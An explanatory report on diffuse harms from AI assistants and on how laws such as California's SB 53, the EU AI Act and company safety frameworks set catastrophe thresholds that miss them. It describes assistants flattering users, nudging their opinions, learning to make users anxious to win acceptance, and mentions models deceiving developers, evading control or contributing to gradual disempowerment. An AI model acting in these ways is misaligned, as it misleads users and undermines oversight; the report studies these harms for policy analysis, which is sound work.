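# Diffuse harms from misaligned AI models and the limits of incident-based catastrophe thresholds

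## Background: AI assistants, misalignment and scale

A diffuse harm has a common cause but is spread over so many people or occasions that each part is small or unremarkable, even though the total is large. Traffic exhaust, for example, makes many people ill, although no doctor can trace a patient's asthma to one car. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may also cause diffuse harm. A slight fault in how an assistant gives advice or states facts can recur in millions of conversations without producing an event that anyone would think to report.

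Laws and company policies on catastrophic AI risk mostly concern single large events. An incident is a bounded event, with a beginning and identifiable consequences, that people can report and investigate. A catastrophe threshold is the amount and kind of harm at which such a law or policy applies. Harm made up of many small effects may never produce an incident, and so may never reach a threshold, however large the total.

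### How developers train an assistant

The AI assistants in this report are language models, which are programs that predict text. Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The program picks one of the more likely candidates, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. In a stage called pretraining, developers run the model on a huge collection of books, websites and other writing. After each prediction, they adjust the parameters slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. The model learns grammar and many facts this way, but it also picks up many of the errors and prejudices in the text.

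A pretrained model continues text, which doesn't always help the user. Given a question, it may produce five more, because questions on the internet often come in lists. Developers therefore add another stage, fine-tuning, to turn the text predictor into an assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the assistant Claude by researchers at its maker, Anthropic, and elsewhere, outlines the common method. People compare answers and indicate which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a separate program, a preference model, to predict which answers people will like. Fine-tuning then uses its scores as a reward, adjusting the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The advantage is that a preference model can grade far more answers than any team of people could read.

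Developers have since added other methods, often generating training examples from a written description of how the model should behave. Human feedback is still central to this stage, according to Sharma and colleagues, and its weaknesses carry over into the finished model.

### Misalignment without malice

Misalignment is a model's pursuit of something other than what its developers and users intend. It requires neither a plan nor ill will, although much of the writing on the subject concerns models that might deceive their developers or resist shutdown. Similarly, a thermostat beside a radiator can work exactly as built and still keep a room cold, because the air at its sensor is warmer than the rest of the room.

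For an assistant, human ratings play the role of the sensor. Developers want accurate and useful answers, but training can reward only answers that score well, and raters often cannot tell whether an answer is right. Sharma and colleagues point to two ways ratings can diverge from what developers want. Human feedback can favour agreement or flattery over accuracy. Most preference data also record what people liked in the moment, so a model fitted closely to those data may serve its users' longer-term interests badly.

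The clearest result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the facts or good advice support. Suppose someone who wants to leave a job and open a café gives a model a budget with no allowance for slow months, and the model warmly praises its thoroughness. They are now a little more confident than the budget warrants, and they have missed one chance to catch the omission.

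Slanted persuasion can be harder to notice because it may involve no false statements. Sharma and colleagues imagine a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. The person understands the site's ecological importance, but while talking with an assistant comes under unconscious pressure to accept that economic needs should override environmental protection. The pressure could equally favor protecting the forest. Either way, the person ends up with a judgment that does not reflect their own values. The assistant could also misstate the person's position in a public comment they ask it to draft because they are short of time. The planning authority would then receive an opinion the person does not hold, though their own view has not changed.

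A model can mislead people by repeating a factual mistake, without pressuring them. In another version of the forest example, the person comes away believing that the site is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. In a more everyday case, a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give, gets the figure for a neighbouring jurisdiction, and moves out a month earlier than necessary. If the mistake lies in the model's parameters, the next tenant who asks is likely to get the same figure.

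Factual mistakes fit the definition of misalignment less clearly than flattery does. If a model makes a mistake because it lacks a piece of information, better data would fix it. The mistake is a form of misalignment when training has rewarded the model for answering confidently rather than admitting doubt, so that it presents a guess as fact. The tenant loses the same month's rent in either case, but the remedy may differ.

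Not every effect on users is a harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who relies on GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars. That person has lost a skill but is no worse at seeing the world accurately or acting on their values. An assistant that changes someone's mind with good evidence has also helped them. The café owner, the resident and the tenant are worse off because each now holds a belief or a judgment, or takes an action, that they would reject if they saw how it came about.

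### One model, many conversations

Human advisers also flatter people, slant their advice and make mistakes, but they don't all have the same faults. A trained model is essentially a file of parameters. The company that runs it loads the same file onto many computers, each of which answers some of the public's questions, so a fault in the file is present in every copy.

Among ten thousand human financial advisers, one may recommend too much property and another too few shares. Their clients lose money in different ways, and some of the advisers' errors run in opposite directions. If a client seeks a second opinion, the second adviser has a fair chance of correcting the first one's mistake. A second opinion from another copy of the same AI model offers much less protection, because the copy is likely to make the same mistake.

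This contrast has limits. The copies do not all give identical answers, because the program picks among likely words partly at random, companies run several versions of a model side by side, and a user's own instructions affect the reply. A shared fault is better understood as a shared tendency that shows up in some proportion of conversations. Human experts also sometimes make the same mistake together. For decades in the twentieth century, childcare books and doctors recommended laying babies on their fronts to sleep, which turned out to raise the risk of sudden infant death. But that mistake needed many authors and many years to spread, whereas a company can introduce a new fault to all its users with one update, and can remove it just as quickly if someone has noticed it.

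ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion by 29 September 2026. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cited in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's because Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, describes it as monthly, so it includes people who open the app only once a month. Adding the two totals would also double-count people who use both products.

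Such counts also leave some people out. *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that many people now encounter AI through summaries in search engines and messaging apps, without choosing to consult a chatbot. It also notes that nearly all knowledge of what people do with ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's aggregate reports.

What those people ask about also matters, because a wrong answer about a medicine does more harm than one about a film. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* includes remarks by Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's work on ChatGPT as a consumer product. Fry said that early use was mostly writing and coding, but that over the past year people had also started to look up other people, places and products and to ask about health and money. He put the volume of search-like queries at roughly a fifth of Google's, although OpenAI has not explained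 how it made the comparison. Even if the true ratio is lower, a growing number of people are asking a single model the sort of question that once led them to a page of competing links.

### A fault in one conversation in a thousand

The scale of AI use creates a problem for rules about catastrophe. If an AI assistant has 100 million conversations a day, a fault that does slight harm in one conversation in a thousand would do that harm 100,000 times a day, or 36.5 million times a year.

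The same fault is nearly invisible to any one user. A person who has three conversations a day has about 1,095 in a year, and would encounter the fault about once on average. If the fault occurs at random, the chance of encountering it at least once in the year is 1 − 0.999^1,095, or about two in three. Most regular users would eventually encounter it, but hardly any would see it often enough to recognise a pattern.

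The figure of 100 million conversations is a round number, and probably a low one for the largest assistants. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reports that ChatGPT's users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. A conversation may contain many prompts, but the average would have to be 25 for that volume to amount to only 100 million conversations. At five prompts each, there would be 500 million conversations a day, and the one-in-a-thousand fault would occur 500,000 times. ChatGPT's weekly audience has grown by about 500 million people since then.

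The rate of one in a thousand is an assumption, but measurements of real conversations make it plausible. Sharma and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, the most common of the severe categories, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rate was higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. These results come from only one company's assistant, and they include conversations that could have misled someone but didn't. However, the one-in-a-thousand ceiling covers only severe potential, so milder cases would add to the total.

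Because distortion is spread unevenly across topics, it may not affect users at random. If it clusters in conversations about relationships or health, some users will never encounter it, while others who keep returning to the same painful subject will encounter it repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues argue that the effects of this repetition compound, because a person who acts on a distorted belief makes their next decision in circumstances the distortion helped to shape. This argument is theoretical, but if it is right, counting separate occasions will understate the harm to the people most exposed.

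The sum counts cases but doesn't measure how bad each one is. If each case wastes a few minutes, 100,000 cases a day are a nuisance that few people would want a law against. If one case in a thousand ends in a serious loss, such as a failed business or an untreated illness, the same fault produces 100 serious losses a day. Those losses would fall on people in different places who don't know each other, and each would have other possible causes. A café owner who runs out of money in February can blame the rent, the weather or the roadworks outside, and has little reason to suspect a few lines of praise from an AI assistant the previous spring.

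User complaints are unlikely to fill the gap. Sharma and colleagues found that in voluntary feedback from Claude users, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

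## What AI laws and company policies count as a catastrophe

California enacted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, on 29 September 2025. New York has since adopted its central definition, and a bill in Congress follows it closely. SB 53 applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. A company's duties therefore depend heavily on which risks count as catastrophic.

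### The definition in SB 53

According to the statute's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk must meet four conditions at once.

The developer's creation, storage, use or release of a frontier model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of materially contributing to the harm. The harm need not have happened yet, and the model need not be its only cause. Diffuse harm could meet this condition, because a company that has measured how often its assistant agrees with users' mistaken ideas about their health can foresee that some users will delay treatment.

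The harm must also include the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares or other equity does not count. The statute does not define serious injury, so it is unclear whether a psychotic episode would qualify.

All of this harm must arise from a single incident. An explosion that killed 51 people would clearly qualify, but it would be very hard to describe 51 deaths as one incident if they happened in separate households over a year, each after a different conversation with a model. A lawyer might argue that the release of a faulty model was itself the incident, but that reading is awkward because the definition also requires the incident to involve the model doing something on a short list.

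The list has three entries:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The duty to report incidents is slightly wider. Developers must report a critical safety incident when a catastrophic risk causes harm, but also when a single death or bodily injury results from a loss of control of the model or from someone stealing or tampering with its parameters. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

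Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not its definition of "catastrophic risk". The Office of Emergency Services will also produce an annual report with aggregated information, but only about critical safety incidents it has reviewed, so the report will leave out harm that never qualified as an incident.

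### How the wording narrowed

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was less strict about the number of events. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the June 2024 version, which counted mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a "critical harm" whether they occurred in a single incident or over "multiple related incidents". That phrase applied only to cyberattacks. The entries on weapons and on serious crimes by autonomous models did not limit the number of events, and a final entry covered other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

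The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed that August changed the phrase to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" but kept the final entry. That entry probably had the best chance of covering diffuse harm of any provision in these texts, because it named no particular conduct and required no single incident. A court would still have had to accept that, for example, a rise in untreated illness was a harm to public safety comparable to a mass-casualty attack. The question never arose, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

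SB 53 was also broader at first. The draft of 8 July 2025, which the same committee analysed in *SB 53* (2025), covered harm arising from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By 5 September, the bill covered only harm arising from a single incident.

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Events that count together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | For cyberattacks, one incident or multiple related incidents; otherwise no limit |
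| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | For cyberattacks, one attack or a series; otherwise no limit |
| SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | More than 100 people | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | A single incident |

The deleted words could matter if, for example, an AI agent stole $20 from each of 60 million bank accounts over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion. The July draft would very likely have covered this as one scheme, but under the enacted law the developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), explains that legislators narrowed the bill in several ways to address opponents' concerns. Its list of changes does not single out this deletion, so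 the reason for it is unclear. The lower casualty figure, by contrast, made the law stricter for harms that occur all at once.

Even the July draft would not have covered flattery or bad advice. It required a "dangerous capability", and the four it listed were similar to the conduct in the final law: help with weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and escape from control.

### New York and Congress

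The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the single-incident requirement and the exclusion of equity losses. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the legislature's original bill or replace its whole text with California's. The late compromise that followed adopted much of California's text but kept several of New York's own provisions.

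New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services will produce an annual report starting in 2028. The act allows that report to recommend changes to any part of the law, so the department could propose a broader definition of catastrophe, which California's annual review has no mandate to do.

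The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would put nearly the same definition into federal law. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, gives a threshold of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The list of conduct is similar but adds help with cyber weapons. Republicans and Democrats introduced the bill together on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no step after its referral to two House committees that day. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

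The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, treats risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. This comparison could include an assistant's many diffuse benefits, such as an hour saved on a tax form or a clearer letter to a landlord, but it would exclude diffuse harms because they fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

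Other federal proposals are less settled. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies, to let the government block unsafe models, and to override state AI laws. The reach of that duty would depend on which harms it required companies to prevent. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a framework from the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee for "catastrophic" risks, and a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Lawsuits could help someone with a serious injury even if the harm didn't meet a catastrophe threshold, but few people would sue over a wasted month.

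### A flattering assistant under SB 53

Suppose a large developer releases a frontier model that praises users' plans too readily. Over a year, 200 people suffer serious physical harm after the model agrees they can stop taking a medicine. A million others each lose $2,000 on ventures it encouraged, for a total of $2 billion. Suppose also that researchers can show that none of these harms would have happened without the flattery, which would be very hard in practice. Both totals are well above the thresholds in SB 53.

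The assistant would still pose no catastrophic risk under the law, because the losses came from about a million separate conversations rather than a single incident.

Deleting the words "single incident" would not change the result, because the definition also requires the model to have done something on the list. The assistant did not help with a weapon, and flattery is not a cyberattack, murder, assault or extortion. The closest entry is theft by false pretense, but that means tricking people out of their property, and the assistant took nobody's property. It did not evade control either, since it behaved as its training had rewarded it for doing, and the developer could have retrained or withdrawn it at any time.

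If legislators also removed the list, the 200 injuries would count, and so would some of the money. The law might treat the losses of users who had put their savings into their own companies as lost equity, which it excludes. SB 53 counts only deaths, serious injuries and lost or damaged property, so it would still leave out the other harms, such as months of wasted effort and political opinions that people hold only because an assistant nudged them towards them.

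Factual mistakes are also hard to count because the definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Many of a model's mistakes come from web pages in its training data, so a developer could often point to the original page. The exclusion makes sense for weapons, where a model adds little danger by repeating what is in a library book, but it makes less sense when an assistant repeats an obscure medical myth to millions of people who would never have found it themselves.

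Some of these gaps follow from the law's purpose. In its findings, the legislature cited AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as reasons for acting, and SB 53 leaves companies' duties under other laws in place.

### Serious incidents and systemic risks in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has two relevant definitions, and diffuse harm fits one of them much better than the other.

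Under Article 3(49), a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, so it can cover a severe case, meaning a grave individual outcome among many mild effects of the same fault. If a user died after an assistant encouraged them to stop a medicine, that death alone could be a serious incident if someone established the link. The smaller losses of a million other users would not count, however large their total.

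Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" far more broadly. It covers risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and that have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the developer to the businesses and people who use the model. The definition does not require a single event or a number of deaths. The main difficulty in applying it to diffuse harm is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and weak models also flatter people and make mistakes.

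The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice counts large-scale manipulation as one of these risks. But after release, developers' duty to report harm depends on whether it qualifies as a serious incident, which is a narrower category. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act recognises harm "at scale" but provides no way to detect patterns across many small cases.

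### Thresholds in company policies

The leading companies had policies on catastrophic risk, with thresholds of their own, before SB 53 required them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold is far higher than California's, but it does not require the harm to come from a single incident. A diffuse harm could in principle reach it, since an average loss of $300 a year for each of a billion users would total $300 billion a year. However, the framework tracks only risks whose harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it immediately or that no feasible measure could put it right. Harm from flattery builds up slowly, and a developer can usually retrain the model, so the framework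 probably would not track it.

The same revision removed persuasion, one of the four categories tracked in OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023. The other three were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, and left it to its usage policies and misuse investigations.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. This comes closer to covering diffuse harm, because the expected harm can build up over many interactions. But the framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone exploits a model's unusual power to persuade.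 An assistant that mildly flatters everyone without being directed to would probably not meet the threshold.

Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar idea of catastrophe to OpenAI's, with examples such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the versions in force from October 2024 until early 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because it considered the capability too poorly understood.

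### Testing the rules on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues studied whether rules for escalating AI incidents to higher authorities would catch the harms they are meant to catch. They designed a method based on AI law and on reporting rules in public health, finance and other fields, and applied it to ten documented incidents.

The method is a flowchart with eight criteria. An assessor considers:

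1. whether AI was a cause;
2. whether the incident is in scope;
3. whether it is one of a few kinds that need immediate action, such as help with a biological weapon;
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents;
5. what kind of harm occurred, and how severe it was on a five-level scale;
6. whether containing it requires international cooperation;
7. whether irreversible damage in one country affects others;
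8. whether it was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness.

The possible outcomes are escalating the incident for an international response, sending an alert, or discarding the incident. Unless an incident needs immediate action, escalation normally requires severity Level 4 ("severe") and cross-border spread.

Of the ten incidents, five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The method worked well for sudden events that were severe in themselves, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. Two diffuse cases were harder to assess. In one, thousands of people used the assistant Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent. The other concerned psychological harm from conversations with AI. About 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users had risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but that figure does not show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed.

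An assessor looking at a single interaction in either case could not establish whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. Both cases escalated only because the fourth criterion let assessors group interactions with a shared root cause and judge their combined severity, a step with no equivalent in SB 53.

Even after grouping, neither case reached Level 4 on the severity scale in any single category of harm when the assessors applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored Level 3 in several categories, and the method has no rule for combining them. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless report that both grouped cases passed the severity test, which is hard to reconcile with a cut-off at Level 4. The assessors seem to have relied partly on their overall judgement.

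Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause authorities to miss harm, based on the exercise and a reading of current law. One is waiting for confirmed harm when the danger is already clear. SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury, which the developer may never find out. International health rules, by contrast, require countries to report even one case of smallpox.

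AI laws and company policies also tend to assess each incident separately. EU rules on digital resilience in finance require firms to assess computer failures together when they have the same root cause, and AI laws could require the same.

Thresholds can also be impractical to test. A developer cannot easily tell from its data whether a model has infringed someone's fundamental rights. SB 53's numerical thresholds are much clearer, but they leave out moderate harm. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but falls below both of the law's thresholds.

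The last pattern matters most for diffuse harm. Laws designed for events work badly for standing conditions, which are ongoing harms across a population with no clear start, end or single incident. If millions of people in many countries use a flattering assistant every day, the harm crosses borders constantly. A rule triggered by cross-border harm would then be triggered all the time, but excluding this kind of harm from the rule would leave it unaddressed. Gomez and colleagues instead suggest tolerances, which are preset levels or rates of harm beyond which a developer must report or act.

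New triggers would not work without agreed definitions and regular data. OpenAI has published figures on users who show signs of mental-health crises, and Anthropic has published figures on conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or actions. These figures measure different things, so they can't be added together. The companies also hold most of the relevant data and, as Gomez and colleagues argue, have the least institutional incentive to report it.

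Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents to cover particular kinds of risk, so their results illustrate these problems but cannot show what share of real harms the rules would miss. They also designed the method they tested, and other assessors might have made different judgement calls. They did not run the incidents through SB 53 or the AI Act, and they base their criticisms of those laws on the wording and on the state of regulation in April 2026. They wrongly list property damage among the outcomes that make the theft of a model reportable under SB 53. Property damage appears in the law's definition for whistleblowers but not in the one for incident reports, so the reporting duty is narrower than they suggest.

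## What makes a harm diffuse

Legislators could not extend a catastrophe rule to diffuse harm without saying exactly which harms they meant. The definition of diffuse harm breaks down into four conditions:

1. its parts have a common cause;
2. they fall on many people or many occasions;
3. each part is too small or too ordinary to make anyone act;
4. the total is large.

Lead in food is an example of a diffuse harm from outside AI. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, points out that nobody can notice the lead in a single meal, but small amounts can slowly damage people's mental health.

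### What each condition rules out

Separate losses count as one diffuse harm only if they share a cause. People lose a great deal of money every year by following bad advice from relatives, colleagues and websites, but no single decision could prevent much of that loss. Deciding what counts as one cause takes some judgement. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) notes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that one could divide the harm from disinformation into Monday's harm, Tuesday's harm and so on, though this would not be useful. For an AI model, a practical test is whether one change, such as retraining it, would remove most of the harm.

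A few small losses cannot add up to a large harm. A tenant who moves out a month early because of an AI model's wrong answer suffers a minor loss. That loss becomes part of a diffuse harm only if many other tenants act on the same answer.

Harms that are individually large usually prompt someone to act. If faulty brakes kill hundreds of drivers in separate crashes, the deaths share a cause and add up to a large total, but each crash brings police and insurers who can look for a defect. The word "ordinary" covers grave outcomes that resemble many others. If an assistant wrongly reassures someone about chest pain and they die, the harm is grave, but the doctor sees a heart attack like any other.

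If an assistant puts an unnecessary comma in every letter, the harm meets all the conditions except a large total. No particular number separates large totals from small ones, so a law would have to choose one.

An AI system's total effect is not always the sum of its effects on individual users. In an example from *TASRA*, a bot persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, and that person has a pleasant walk. If a million copies persuade a million people to go at once, the park becomes terribly crowded. In one of the taxonomy's fictional stories, a chatbot often advises young adults to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. It does well in a trial that does not include whole groups of friends. After more than half of people in their twenties start using it, friends find that they have all had the same advice, and many decide together to leave their jobs or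 colleges. Unemployment rises, an effect the developer could not have found by studying each user separately.

### Harm across people and within one person

Some diffuse harm is spread thinly across a population. For example, a million taxpayers might each miss a $20 deduction because an assistant misread the same rule for all of them. Most would never think about the answer again after using it once.

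Harm can also build up within one person over months. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and contains nothing prohibited. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same account and learns which explanations the person accepts. The person may then find it harder to consider other explanations.

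The replies also affect one another. Repetition can make an answer seem more credible, and personal details that someone mentions on separate occasions can reveal much more when combined. A later reply can undo the effect of an earlier one.

Both kinds of harm can come from the same product. In another story from *TASRA*, a company with over a billion users offers an email assistant that suggests replies and privately explains the reason for each. Users accept more suggestions when the explanations make them nervous about offending someone, so the assistant learns to make them nervous. Each user gradually becomes more guarded, and a large part of the population becomes more distrustful, but it takes years for everyone to notice the pattern.

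Li, Jiang and Liu use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use. They argue that this happens when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single answers or identifiable incidents. They give three reasons why such harms are harder to see. First, testers can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of independent judgement leaves no equally clear record. Second, causes are difficult to separate. A user may grow more isolated because of the assistant, or may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Third, researchers have to decide which outcome to measure, for how long and against what baseline, while a test of single answers usually has an obvious target.

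If the thesis is right, a developer whose testers found no unacceptable answer in a sample still cannot conclude that the assistant is safe for months of use. Longer test conversations would not solve the problem if testers graded only the final reply.

Li, Jiang and Liu also warn that repeated use is not itself harm. People often ask for advice because they want to change what they think or do, and regular use may help them learn or feel less lonely. To show harm, researchers have to name a bad outcome and examine whether AI use contributed to it, which can be difficult. The paper discusses a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the type of chatbot and conversation that participants received made no significant difference to the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to fare worse. Since the researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, heavy use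 may have been a symptom of people's problems rather than their cause.

The thesis rests largely on an analogy with social media, so it gives reasons to look for harm but no estimate of how much there is. The research on social media is mixed, and one study of adolescents found that using it was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others and little change for the rest. An average over all users of an AI assistant could likewise hide harm to some of them.

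### Diffuse harm and slow catastrophes

Several writers have described how AI could gradually cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Their scenarios resemble diffuse harm because they can begin without a sudden disaster, but they differ in their causes and how they end.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". SB 53 contains a similar restriction. Kasirzadeh argues that smaller disruptions could instead weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights have weakened society by the time an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids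 on three continents. Many AI systems contribute, and some do exactly what malicious users want.

The polycrisis that Bales describes also involves several kinds of harm, which interact to make the total much greater than the sum of the separate harms. For example, people who feel alienated by inequality may be more susceptible to disinformation, and a government busy responding to cyberattacks has fewer resources for other problems. Bales argues that this future is plausible enough to study, not that it is the most likely one. A polycrisis could end in an extreme concentration of power or in humans losing control of a society that AI largely runs. It could also help AI systems seize power, but the argument does not depend on that.

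*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and participation, which AI could replace. A state that raised most of its revenue from AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens than one that relied on taxing their wages. People could lose their influence permanently even if every AI system did what its designers intended. Retraining a model, which can stop it from flattering people, would not give them back their place in the economy.

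The closest comparison is the first part of *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure than the goals they care about. For example, it is easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. In his scenario, people gradually lose the ability to steer society as AI systems become better at pursuing measurable goals, and there may be no point at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. The scenario requires misalignment, because it describes what would happen if developers failed to make AI systems try to do what people want.

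In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman doubted that this slow phase would last. He expected that people would either use fairly well-aligned AI to fix the problems or, if they could no longer fix them, lose control almost completely. Christiano agreed that the period could look brief to an observer.

| Idea | What builds up | Requires misaligned AI? | Ends in irreversible loss for humanity? |
|---|---|---|---|
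| Diffuse harm | Many small effects of one cause | No | Not necessarily |
| Accumulative existential risk | Different disruptions from many AI systems | No | Yes, after a triggering event |
| Polycrisis | Different harms that make each other worse | No | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Replacement of people by AI | No | Yes |
| "You get what you measure" | Pursuit of measurable goals in place of real ones | Yes | Yes |

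A diffuse harm can still be irreversible for the people who suffer it, since correcting the model will not restore their savings or health.

### Hard cases

The sexualised images that people made with Grok meet only some of the conditions. At the peak, thousands of users acting independently produced about 6,700 images an hour, including some of minors, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite from the organisation AI Forensics. The images had a common cause in that one product generated them and its developer could have blocked them. But a single image can seriously harm the person it shows, and the episode was conspicuous enough for regulators to respond. It was also mass misuse, in which the model gave users what they asked for. It resembles diffuse harm mainly because assessors had to group the images to see how severe the harm was.

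A chatbot fault that is mild for most people and fatal for a few produces both incidents and diffuse harm. Most users of an overly agreeable chatbot end up with a slightly inflated opinion of a poem or a business plan, but a user with psychosis may become more certain of a delusion, stop treatment and die. If a relative or doctor connects the death with the chatbot, the death becomes an incident and may lead to a lawsuit. The mild effects remain diffuse, as do any deaths that nobody connects with the chatbot because they look like other deaths from mental illness. There are therefore likely to be more severe cases than known incidents.

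A slight political slant in an AI assistant can affect many people, though one answer rarely changes anyone's views much. The combined effect is harmful if the assistant changes people's minds by leaving out facts or alternatives they would have wanted to consider, whichever party benefits. Much of that harm may fall on the public rather than on individual users, because a slight shift in one voter's views does that voter little harm, but the same shift among many voters could decide a close election.

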